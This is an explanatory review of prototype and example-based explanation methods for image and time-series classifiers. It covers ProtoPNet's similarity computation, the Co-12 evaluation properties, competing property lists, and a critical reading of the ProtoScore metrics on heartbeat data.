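# How to judge prototype and example-based explanations of neural networks: the proposed properties and their measurement

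## How prototype and example-based explanations work

Example-based explanations account for a machine learning model's output by showing whole data points, or crops of them, that resemble the input or typify a class. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field concerned with making the behaviour of such models understandable to people. For images, the better-known kind of explanation is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the output. A saliency map only marks a region, whereas an example also gives the viewer something to compare that region with, such as a sparrow whose head looks like the one in the input. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) connects the approach to psychological research on how people use examples to understand things and to argue.

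A system can use similarity to explain its output in three ways. It can retrieve similar cases from its training data, compare the input with stored prototypes of whole examples, or compare parts of the input with stored prototypes of parts.

### Retrieved cases and whole-example prototypes

Retrieval works on an already trained network. It searches the training set for the examples nearest to the new input and shows them to the user. The space in which distance is measured matters, because distances between raw pixels describe the data but give little information about the network. Many methods therefore measure distance in the network's latent space, the space of number vectors in which it represents inputs.

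*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) surveyed an older variant, the twin system. A neural network makes the prediction, and a separate case-based reasoner, a program that handles new problems by looking up similar old ones, runs on the same data and supplies the explanation. In their example, a network predicts house prices accurately but opaquely. The reasoner uses weights extracted from the network for size, location and number of rooms to find comparable houses with known prices. From 1999 on, a South Korean group tested several ways of extracting such weights. One method sets a feature to zero, records how much the prediction changes, and averages the change over the training set. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 34 papers on true twins, describing 21 distinct systems.

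Retrieved neighbours show the user that two cases count as similar but not why. Poché and colleagues point out that someone who sees two round red objects may think the model matched them by colour when it relied on shape.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built the comparison into the network. Their model reads handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers, and the network measures the squared distance from that code to each of 15 prototypes, which are also vectors of 40 numbers. Weighted sums of these distances give the class scores. To keep the prototypes meaningful, two extra terms in the training objective pull every prototype towards some training example and every training example towards some prototype. A decoder then turns each prototype back into a picture. The model reached 99.22%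 accuracy on test digits, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. Digits are easy, though, and the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures for natural photographs.

That last observation comes from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019), which dropped the decoder and made the prototypes smaller. It introduced ProtoPNet, the first part-prototype network, an image classifier that decides by how strongly learned image parts appear in the input.

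### One photograph through ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues developed ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which has since become the standard test bed for these models. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with bounding boxes, outlines of the birds, attribute labels and the locations of body parts. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) value these annotations because they let researchers check what a prototype responds to. ProtoPNet itself learns only from the species labels, on photographs cropped to the bird.

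A convolutional network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map, which is a grid of 7 by 7 cells that each hold a vector of a few hundred numbers. Each cell's position corresponds to a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and the network has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all.

The network computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity:

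similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is large when the distance is tiny and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, because the fraction approaches 1. The 49 values for one prototype form its similarity map. The network keeps only the largest value, so the prototype's score reflects its best match anywhere in the picture. A final layer multiplies the scores by class weights and adds them up, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities.

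Shrink all this to two species, woodpecker and sparrow, with a head and a wing prototype each, and a woodpecker photograph with only four cells. Let ε be 0.0001 and use natural logarithms. Suppose the squared distances from the woodpecker-head prototype to the four cells are 0.50, 0.01, 0.30 and 0.80. The similarities are then 1.10, 4.61, 1.47 and 0.81, and the network keeps 4.61. The other prototypes go through the same step, with invented distances again:

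| Prototype | d² to the closest cell | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Woodpecker wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Sparrow head | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Sparrow wing | 0.40 | 1.25 |

In the first stage of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The woodpecker sum is 4.61 + 3.04 − 0.5 × (1.79 + 1.25) = 6.13, and the sparrow sum is −0.78. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning such as "it is a woodpecker because it is not a sparrow". If those weights reach zero, the sums become 7.65 and 3.04, and softmax gives the woodpecker a probability of 99%.

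The sparrow still scores 3.04 from two mediocre matches. Similarity never reaches zero under this formula, so in the full model all 2,000 prototypes contribute to every decision, most of them weakly. In Chen and colleagues' own example, a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of its species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing.

To show a match to a person, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, lay it over the image as a heat map, and draw a box around the best-matching patch. To show the prototype itself, they crop the training photograph it came from to the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values in the enlarged map. Because this cut-off is relative to the map, it yields a neat rectangle whether the match is close or poor. The pixels inside the box also may not have produced the score; *Pixel-Grounded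 Prototypical Part Networks* argues that these heat maps mislead about location.

Prototypes can have such pictures because of how the network is trained. The first stage adjusts the prototypes and the convolutional layers together, so that each training photograph has some cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another. The second stage, called projection, moves each prototype onto the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of its species. From then on, the prototype is exactly the network's encoding of a patch in a real photograph. The last stage adjusts only the final weights.

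Using prototypes reduces accuracy modestly at most. On cropped CUB photographs, across six underlying networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 above that of the same network without prototypes.

### Later designs, and global versus local explanations

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a decision tree with a prototype at each branching point. The branch an image takes depends on whether the part is present. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which species share a pool of 202 prototypes. ProtoPool scores each prototype by its maximum similarity minus its average similarity over the image, which favours prototypes that match one narrow spot. In *PIP-Net*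 (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), the prototypes compete for each cell and the model uses only non-negative weights, so an image without familiar parts scores near zero for every class and the model can abstain.

A global explanation is the entire set of prototypes with their links to the classes, while a local explanation covers a single input. In ProtoTree, the global explanation is a tree with about 200 prototypes that one could print out, and the local explanation is the path that one photograph takes through the tree, which passes about eight prototypes. ProtoPNet has no such short path, so its global and local explanations on CUB both include 2,000 prototypes, although a published figure shows only a few.

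Designers disagree about whether a tree should keep its explanations short by reasoning from the prototypes an image lacks. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert consider this a strength because it requires fewer prototypes and resembles the way people narrow down a guess. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree may then call a bird a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which is true of sparrows but also of many other birds.

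### True to the model, or convincing to people

All of these networks have their explanations built in, whereas a twin system adds one afterwards (post hoc). Li and colleagues gave the standard argument for building them in, which is that one may easily construct several convincing but conflicting explanations for a finished black box, none of which is the real reason for its output. A network that computes its answer from prototypes seems to avoid this problem. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri and colleagues (2025) list three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: its decision layer is a simple linear model, its decisions rest on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two, but the third has to be tested for each trained model.

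*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the reasoning behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies directly to prototype and example-based explanations. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might read a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the explanation persuasive, and wrongly take it for the model's actual reasoning.

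An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that human judgement of explanations measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness.

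They also warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. Attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word, were considered inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, are more confident about part-prototype networks. They consider the reasoning correct by design, except for the visualization step that maps a prototype's latent vector to an image patch.

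The two positions are closer than they look. Anyone with the similarity scores and the weights can redo the sum, as in the woodpecker example, and get the model's exact answer. But the user of a ProtoPNet sees pictures, and "this looks like that" is a statement about those pictures, so the exception covers most of what the user takes in.

Researchers also haven't settled how to test for faithfulness. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes this as an open validation problem, because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must use proxies that rest on different assumptions.

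### Why selected pictures are weak evidence

For years, the usual evidence that a prototype method worked was a figure with good-looking matches. Chen and colleagues' main text shows the nearest image patches for three prototypes: albatross heads, yellow wing stripes and the feet of a gull. They write that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one meaning, but give no count. They had considered measuring this, but the existing dataset of labelled visual concepts did not suit a network for telling bird species apart. The three prototypes are a small, non-random sample of the 2,000. Pairing every prototype with every CUB photograph would give more than 23 million matches to choose from.

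A figure that shows only a prototype's best match can hide what else the prototype responds to, as a toy example from Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrates. A network has to sort clip-art scenes of children into happy and sad, and the children are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog. Since either object signals the same class, training may produce one prototype that responds to both. If the figure shows only its best match, a sun, the prototype seems to detect only suns, and readers would have to see further matches to learn that it also responds to dogs.

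Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that an evocative graphic gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the phenomenon faithfully, and that inspecting examples by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not. They recommend stating hypotheses that could turn out false. For example, researchers can make the claim "This prototype detects woodpecker heads" falsifiable by specifying how often its best matches should land on a head, then test it by counting how many do.

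Few researchers measured the quality of these explanations. The 2020 survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* reported no known method for evaluating example-based explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that each introduced an XAI method. One in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, and one in five tested with users. Medical imaging has been slow to change, even though a misleading explanation there could do real harm. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 core papers from that field. Of these, 26 offer explanations by parts or cases, and four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful.

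Nauta, Trienes and colleagues proposed judging an explanation on twelve specific properties, called the Co-12 properties, instead of on whether it looks right. They also collected quantitative methods for evaluating these properties.

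## The properties proposed in reviews and position papers

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues drew the twelve Co-12 properties from earlier writing about good explanations, not from experiments. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, they merged different names for the same idea and tried to keep the resulting properties from overlapping. The list therefore records what researchers think an explanation should be like. Only tests can show whether explanations with these properties help anyone.

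### The review behind the Co-12

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with forms of "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and found 606. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. Of those 312, 58% measured some aspect of explanation quality and 22% ran a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, so about one new method in twenty was tested with the kind of person meant to use it.

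A third of the papers relied on anecdotes alone, though this share fell over the period. The share with a user study stayed at around 20%. Researchers who measured explanation quality usually measured one or two properties. In 73 papers they measured exactly one, often coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe.

Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a far lower rate of user studies. Of 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability, only 253 used terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and only 128, or 0.7%, reported a human study. The gap between 22% and 0.7% probably comes from the samples. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues went through papers from a few selective conferences one by one, whereas Suh and colleagues searched a much broader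 set for particular wording and could have missed some human studies. Neither count is specific to prototypes.

The table below defines the twelve properties. The questions in the last column follow Nauta and Seifert, who applied the list to part-prototype networks.

| Group | Property | Definition | Question for a part-prototype network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model | Do the pictures show what produced the scores? |
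| Content | Completeness | The explanation covers enough of the model: its output (output-completeness) and its inner workings (reasoning-completeness) | Do the prototypes account for the whole answer? |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations, also from a retrained model | Does a second training run yield the same prototypes? |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Does a slightly altered photograph match the same prototypes? |
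| Content | Contrastivity | The explanation separates this outcome from others and answers "why not?" or "what if?" | Which prototypes would have changed the answer? |
| Content | Covariate complexity | People can understand the features in the explanation and how they interact | Does each prototype stand for one recognisable thing? |
| Presentation | Compactness | The explanation is short and free of repeats | How many prototypes are there, and how many are duplicates? |
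| Presentation | Composition | The format and organisation make the explanation clear | Is one patch per prototype enough, and is a tree clearer than a list? |
| Presentation | Confidence | The explanation includes accurate information about certainty | Can the user tell when the network is unsure? |
| User | Context | The explanation suits the user's needs and expertise | Do the prototypes help this person with this task? |
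| User | Coherence | The explanation agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs | Do the prototypes match what an expert would point to? |
| User | Controllability | The user can interact with the explanation or correct it | Can the user remove a bad prototype? |

Some of these properties are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct, because the model does use it, but it is not coherent with what people know about dogs. Correctness also differs from completeness. An explanation that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct and still leave most of the output unexplained, while one that marks the whole image is complete but probably wrong about which pixels matter. Other researchers use "consistency" for whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different images, so this report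 calls the Co-12 property "run consistency".

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues don't expect any method to do well on all twelve properties, because a complete explanation is rarely compact, and a correct explanation of a bad model will look unreasonable. They ask researchers to justify their trade-offs and suggest presenting the results as a profile that shows a method's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

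### What holds "by design"

Nauta and Seifert argue that some of the properties need no measurement for part-prototype networks. A post hoc explanation method is a different function from the model it explains, so the two may disagree. A part-prototype network computes its answer from the same prototype scores that serve as its explanation, so the model and the explanation method are the same function.

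Nauta and Seifert draw three conclusions from this. The reasoning in the explanation is correct, because it is the model's own reasoning. The explanation is output-complete, because nothing outside it contributes to the output. It is also contrastive, because if the explanation fully determines the answer, two photographs with different answers must have different explanations.

The logic is sound, but its strength depends on what counts as the explanation. If the explanation is the entire function f, it is correct and complete, but nobody can read it, because it includes the millions of multiplications in the convolutional network that turns pixels into vectors. If the explanation is the list of similarity scores and weights, it determines the answer but leaves out how the scores were computed. If the explanation is the set of pictures that a user sees, e = f no longer holds.

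Nauta and Seifert accept part of this. They claim output-completeness by design for these models, but not full reasoning-completeness, because the models intentionally leave the calculations of the underlying network out of the explanation. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, they introduce ProtoScore, a framework for scoring prototype methods on images and time series. They exclude completeness from the scores because they consider both kinds met by design, on the grounds that the explanation is equivalent to the model. That claim is too strong, because the networks they describe also begin with an encoder, and no prototype shows how the encoder works.

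The guarantee of contrastivity is weak. In ProtoPNet, a photograph of a woodpecker and one of a sparrow come with the same 2,000 prototypes, and their explanations differ only in the scores. The scores must differ, but the difference could be small, and a person might not notice it. Nauta and Seifert themselves propose checking whether a prototype of a red beak matches a different place in the photograph from a prototype of a long tail, and whether a separate classifier can recover the species from the prototype scores. Such checks are worth running because researchers who later measured contrastivity in PIP-Net found that it failed.

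The design makes "what if?" questions easier to answer. With ProtoTree, unlike with a saliency map, a user can start at the predicted species and trace the path back up the tree to the branching point where the presence or absence of one prototype would have led to another species.

#### The picture

Nauta and Seifert do not consider the prototype pictures correct by design. They recommend testing the pictures with artificial images in which the decisive feature is known, or by deleting the highlighted patches and measuring how the score changes. The deletion test has to remove every good match, not just the best one, because a prototype that represents a car tyre will still match another tyre if only one is masked.

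Even when a patch is placed accurately, its meaning can be unclear. Elhadri and colleagues, who surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models in *This looks like what?*, point out that a rectangular patch often contains several things. Their example is a ProtoPNet with prototypes for neighbourhoods with high and low house prices. Each of its large patches covers several elements of the scene, so a viewer can't tell which element drove the decision, and the similarity score doesn't help because it is a single number.

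Elhadri and colleagues conclude that part-prototype models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because they learn their prototypes without supervision that ties them to human concepts. Christin Seifert is an author of both this survey and the "by design" argument. The two positions are compatible, because the design guarantees only that the network adds up scores, not what those scores mean.

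#### The user

Output-completeness by design also doesn't guarantee that a person could work out the model's output from the explanation. For example, a sum with 2,000 terms determines the output exactly, but few people would follow it. Nauta and Seifert call this further property human-output-completeness. They propose testing it by forward simulation, in which a person sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's output. A low score shows that there is a problem but not what caused it, which could be, for example, misleading pictures, obscure prototypes or too many prototypes.

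The argument also covers only one trained network at a time. A trained network always gives the same photograph the same explanation, but training involves random starting values and a random order of images. Elhadri and colleagues report that different training runs lead to significantly different prototypes. Each run's explanation can be correct for its own network, but a user would be wrong to take any of them as the reason why such birds belong to this species.

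So the design establishes that the scores and weights account for the output of one particular network, which most post hoc methods cannot do. But Nauta and Seifert agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that interpretable models should meet the same standards as post hoc explanations, which would make little sense if the design alone guaranteed that they did.

### Other lists of properties

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, proposed a shorter list for models that explain themselves. They define three requirements:

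- A model is transparent if it performs its task with its concepts (here, prototypes) and without a complex black box, and if it can show those concepts as inputs, such as images.
- It is diverse if its concepts carry non-overlapping information in the latent space.
- It is trustworthy if it performs as well as the closest black-box model, gives similar images similar explanations, and shows the real contribution of the input features.

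The ProtoVAE paper assesses six models against its three requirements and finds that ProtoPNet meets only one, transparency. ProtoVAE, the model the paper introduces, is the only one that meets all three. These verdicts are based largely on reasoning about how each model works, and a list of requirements written alongside a new model is likely to suit that model.

Their notion of trustworthiness combines correctness and continuity with predictive accuracy, which Nauta, Trienes and colleagues deliberately left out. The husky example shows why this omission was right. If accuracy counts towards explanation quality, a truthful explanation scores lower because of the classifier's mistakes, although exposing those mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. Someone choosing between two systems needs to know how accurate each one is, but can look that up separately.

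Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024) later turned the three requirements into measurements in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*. They observed that researchers had generally assumed transparency from the architecture and at best confirmed it by looking at prototypes. When they checked, most existing models had prototypes that in effect play no part in prediction, a problem they call ghosting. This is a further gap in the "by design" argument, because a global explanation that displays such prototypes misrepresents which concepts the model needs, even if every sum is right.

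Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2023), set out requirements for prototypes. Each prototype should correspond to a distinct thing that people recognise, and no two should represent the same thing. A prototype should also stay the same when the part it represents is shifted, rotated or resized, and it should be relevant to the task. The network should learn its prototypes with as little labelling of concepts as possible, since labels are expensive.

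They then inspected ProtoPNet and ProtoTree by eye, before running a user study. One ProtoPNet prototype for the rusty blackbird shows the bird's neck, but its closest matches in test photographs are a mix of eyes, beaks and necks. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe show the neck. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis also matches wheels, tracks and the whole vehicle. ProtoTree has fewer duplicates, but the prototypes near the top of the tree, which many species share, are hard to understand. A few chosen examples can't show how common these faults are, but they are enough to refute the claim that every prototype stands for one distinct part, which a few good examples could not prove.

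This list omits faithfulness to the model, which can conflict with the demand for relevance. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues say that a car classifier should have prototypes of wheels and doors and none of pedestrians. But if the classifier has learned to use pedestrians as a clue, a correct explanation should include a pedestrian prototype. The fault is then in the model, and a method that hides the prototype makes the explanation worse.

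#### Criteria for other kinds of examples

The requirements also change with the job an example does. A counterfactual example is a case close to the input for which the model gives a different prediction. For someone whose loan application failed, it could be a similar applicant who got the loan. Poché and colleagues collected six criteria for counterfactuals:

- plausibility: the example is realistic;
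- validity: the model really does predict something else for it;
- sparsity: it differs from the input in few features;
- proximity: it lies close to the input;
- diversity: several counterfactuals differ from one another;
- actionability: the user can rule out changes that are impossible, such as becoming younger.

Real training examples are automatically plausible, but a sparse dataset may contain none close enough to the input to be useful. A method can generate examples as close to the input as needed, but generated images are often unrealistic.

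A semi-factual example, by contrast, shows how much the input could change without changing the prediction, such as how much more the applicant could have earned and still received the same answer. It should therefore lie as far from the input as possible while keeping the same prediction. Because a counterfactual should lie close to the input, no single distance score can rank both kinds of example.

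For whole-example prototypes, Poché and colleagues describe ProtoSelect, which draws a ball of fixed radius around each prototype. It minimises the number of prototypes, the number of training examples outside every ball of their own class, and the number inside a ball of another class. This adds a requirement missing from the Co-12, that prototypes should represent the data. Monke and colleagues noticed the same gap and added two properties to their framework, input completeness and latent-space cohesion.

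### Which properties recur

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed ways to evaluate explanations without testing them on users. They assembled 41 groups of measures from 362 publications and sorted them under seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Coverage here means that the method can explain every case, not that the explanations represent the training data. Efficiency is how much computation an explanation requires. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues had excluded it because it does not affect the quality of the result.

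They also tabulated 30 earlier reviews, 16 of which organise their measures under named properties. Fourteen of the 16 include correctness, faithfulness or fidelity, and nine include continuity, stability or robustness. Only the two that use the Co-12 include context or controllability. The reviews agree less about fidelity than it appears, because many researchers use the word to mean that outputs match. A simple model trained to imitate a neural network can match its outputs but compute them quite differently.

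The next table sets four of the lists side by side.

| Requirement | Co-12 | Gautam and colleagues | Sinhamahapatra and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | Correctness | Trustworthiness | – | Fidelity |
| Similar explanations for similar inputs | Continuity | Trustworthiness | Transformation invariance | Continuity |
| Same explanation on repetition | Consistency | – | – | Consistency |
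| Short, or free of repeats | Compactness | Diversity | Disentanglement | Parsimony |
| Meaningful to people | Covariate complexity, coherence | – | Human-understandable | Plausibility |
| Relevant to the task | – | – | Relevance | – |
| Accurate predictions | – | Trustworthiness | – | – |
| Suited to the user and open to correction | Context, controllability | – | – | – |

All four lists include continuity and some limit on length or repetition, but the definitions differ. Gautam and colleagues define diversity in the latent space, while Sinhamahapatra and colleagues ask for differences that a person would recognise. Two prototypes can be far apart in the latent space even though both look like a grebe's neck. Neither of the two lists written for prototypes includes run consistency, although the prototypes change when someone retrains the network.

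### Properties that need a user

Context, coherence and controllability can be defined only for a specific user. The same ten patches may suit an ornithologist and mean nothing to a beginner, so context cannot be measured from the patches alone. Coherence depends on the user's beliefs, and controllability on what the user can do with the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues left out some earlier properties because those properties do not translate directly into evaluation without users. Monke and colleagues likewise left context and coherence to user studies.

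Researchers have nevertheless devised substitutes for testing with users, which Nauta, Trienes and colleagues catalogued. To measure context, they can assign a penalty to each change that a counterfactual would require of a user, with an infinite penalty for impossible changes such as becoming younger. They can also simulate users, for instance by declaring some input features untrustworthy and assuming that people would reject predictions that depend on them. Researchers usually measure coherence by comparing explanations with existing human labels. All these methods rely on assumptions about users, and their results are only as good as those assumptions.

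Covariate complexity belongs to the content group, but it has the same difficulty. Nauta and Seifert say that measuring it requires either human participants or human annotations, and that annotations can mislead. A prototype may respond to a colour or texture that people would recognise at once but nobody labelled.

The papers disagree about whether controllability applies to prototype networks at all. Monke and colleagues exclude it because current models are static and the same for every user. Nauta and Seifert consider it one of the design's main advantages because the explanation is part of the model, so a user who disables a prototype also changes how the model makes decisions. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPDebug, a system that already allows this kind of control. Users flag misleading prototypes, and the model then learns to avoid them. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such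 feedback can lower accuracy when the features that work for the model differ from those people expect, and that a malicious user could corrupt the model.

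## Scores computed from distances and prototype counts

A researcher can score a model on several of the Co-12 properties using only the trained model and its data. ProtoScore, the framework of Monke and colleagues, covers seven of them. It works on models that store prototypes of whole examples and have both an encoder and a decoder, like the digit classifier of Li and colleagues. ProtoPNet has no decoder, so it would need changes before ProtoScore could be applied to it.

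The framework first encodes the training data and separates it by true class. It then runs k-means on each class to divide the points into clusters, each centered on the average of its points, called the centroid. It tries 2 to 15 clusters per class and keeps the number that separates the points best. Several scores depend on where the prototypes lie relative to these clusters.

Monke and colleagues leave out completeness, controllability, context, coherence and composition, the last because they treat it as a choice about display that has nothing to do with the prototype method. They add input completeness, the degree to which the prototypes represent the training data, and cohesion of the latent space, the degree to which the encoded data form separate clusters. Cohesion describes the model more than its explanation, since users never see the latent space, but they argue that a badly organised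 space yields bad prototypes.

### The nine scores

In the table, d is the Euclidean distance between two points in the latent space, and M is the number of prototypes. The silhouette of a point is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to the points in its own cluster and b is its mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster. It approaches 1 for a point deep inside its cluster and is 0 for a point halfway between two clusters.

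| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correctness | share of data points for which the model predicts the same class as for their decoded prototype |
| Consistency | exp(−mean d between each prototype and its counterpart in a retrained model) |
| Continuity | exp(−mean d between the nearest prototype of an input and that of the same input with slight noise) |
| Contrastivity | mean d between pairs of prototypes |
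| Covariate complexity | silhouette of the prototypes |
| Compactness | exp(−0.08 × (M − 1)) |
| Confidence | exp(−mean d between each data point and its nearest prototype) |
| Input completeness | share of clusters with a prototype closer to the centroid than the cluster's average point |
| Cohesion of latent space | mean silhouette of the centroids |

Each score is meant to run from 0 (poor) to 1 (best), and the total is their plain average.

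For correctness, Monke and colleagues considered using artificial data with known prototypes. They decided against it because a model that had learned the data badly would get a low score even if its explanation described the model accurately. They compare predictions instead, which catches one real fault on SAWSINE, an artificial set of sensor signals in two equal classes. Two models have a classification loss (a measure of the classifier's errors) of 0.00 on this data but score only 0.50 on correctness. They separate the classes almost perfectly, but when their decoded prototypes are fed back in, the predictions disagree half the time, so a user would see signals that the model itself puts in the wrong class.

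A perfect correctness score, however, proves little. A model that gives every input the same label scores 1.00, because all its predictions match.

### Two methods on heartbeat recordings

In the main worked example, Monke and colleagues compared two methods on ECG200, a set of 200 single-heartbeat recordings, 133 normal and 67 abnormal. Model-agnostic prototypes (MAP), introduced in *Example or Prototype?* (Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022), trains an encoder and a decoder alongside an existing classifier and uses k-means centroids in the latent space as prototypes. Model-specific prototypes (MSP) learns its prototypes and its classifier together. The comparison covered five models of each kind, most of them trained for different lengths of time. Each model had four prototypes.

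| Score | MAP, five models | MSP, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.69–0.88 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.28–0.46 | 0.37–0.60 |
| Continuity | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Contrastivity | 0.30–0.43 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Covariate complexity | 0.65–0.69 | 0.50–0.74 |
| Compactness | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | 0.60–0.69 | 0.43–0.66 |
| Input completeness | 0.57–0.80 | 0.00–0.20 |
| Cohesion of latent space | 0.63–0.66 | 0.39–0.73 |
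| Total | 0.65–0.68 | 0.56–0.64 |

MAP's lead over MSP in the totals comes entirely from input completeness. Without that score, both methods average 0.66, and the best single model uses MSP and scores 0.70. Monke and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the totals that MAP reliably generates high-quality prototypes.

Input completeness also favors MAP by construction. It measures how close the prototypes lie to k-means centroids, and MAP's prototypes are k-means centroids, although MAP computes them over all the data and ProtoScore computes them separately for each class. Even the differences among the MAP models' scores may not reflect how good their prototypes are. The first model has six clusters, four of which have a representative prototype, so it scores 4/6 = 0.67. The other four scores match 4/5, 4/6, 4/7 and 4/7. With only four prototypes each, the models probably all got the highest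 score they could, and their scores differ because k-means found different numbers of clusters.

Obermair and colleagues measure representativeness without clusters. For each data point, they convert its distances to all other points into probabilities, with higher probabilities for nearer points. They repeat this after replacing every point with its nearest decoded prototype, then calculate how far the two sets of probabilities diverge. A divergence of zero means that the prototypes preserve which points are close to each other. This method avoids choosing an arbitrary number of clusters, but it relies on distances between raw signals, which describe the data rather than the network.

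Three of the MSP models score 1.00 on correctness and 0.00 on input completeness. Monke and colleagues suggest MSP for tasks where correctness and consistency matter most, but the training details cast doubt on these perfect scores. Two of the three models were trained for only one pass through the data, and their classification losses were 0.64 and 0.75. A classifier that ignored the heartbeat and always gave the odds of 133 to 67 would have a loss of 0.64. The third model's loss was far worse, at 1.48. The two MSP models that did learn to classify, with losses of 0.24 and 0.12, score 0.86 and 0.96. The other three may have given every heartbeat the same label, which would explain their scores, but the published tables contain no accuracies to confirm this.

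#### Equal weights

Even with equal weights, the average of the nine scores depends on which scores are included. Two of the nine are silhouettes, and three depend on the k-means clusters. Compactness is the same for all ten ECG200 models because the researchers set the number of prototypes, so it adds 0.09 to every total and does not help distinguish the models.

On FordB, a set of engine-noise recordings, one MAP model has a correctness of 0.54, barely better than chance. Its total score is still 0.63, partly because it scores 1.00 for input completeness and 0.96 for continuity. Monke and colleagues warn that a total can hide this kind of weakness and propose letting users set the weights. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would do better to read the nine scores separately, in keeping with the profile that Nauta, Trienes and colleagues recommend.

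#### The outlier test

To check whether the scores were sensible, Monke and colleagues added noise to 3% of the SAWSINE signals and scored the same models again. Correctness, continuity and confidence fell by at most three percentage points. Consistency, contrastivity and compactness did not change because they depend only on the prototypes. One MSP model's input completeness dropped from 0.33 to 0.11. Its covariate complexity rose from 0.67 to 0.74, which means the noise improved the explanation by that measure.

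Several printed totals in this test do not equal the average of their nine scores. For example, the second MAP model's scores average 0.67 before the noise and 0.66 after it, but its printed total rises from 0.67 to 0.70.

Monke and colleagues take the results as support for the framework because the scores respond in a generally predictable way. That is a fair reading of how the scores respond to noisy data. Testing whether they detect bad explanations would instead require leaving the data unchanged and damaging the explanation, for instance by replacing the prototypes with random training examples.

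### The scale of the latent space

Consistency, continuity and confidence all have the form exp(−distance), and contrastivity is itself a distance. These scores can be compared between models only if the models' distances are on the same scale, and nothing in a neural network fixes that scale.

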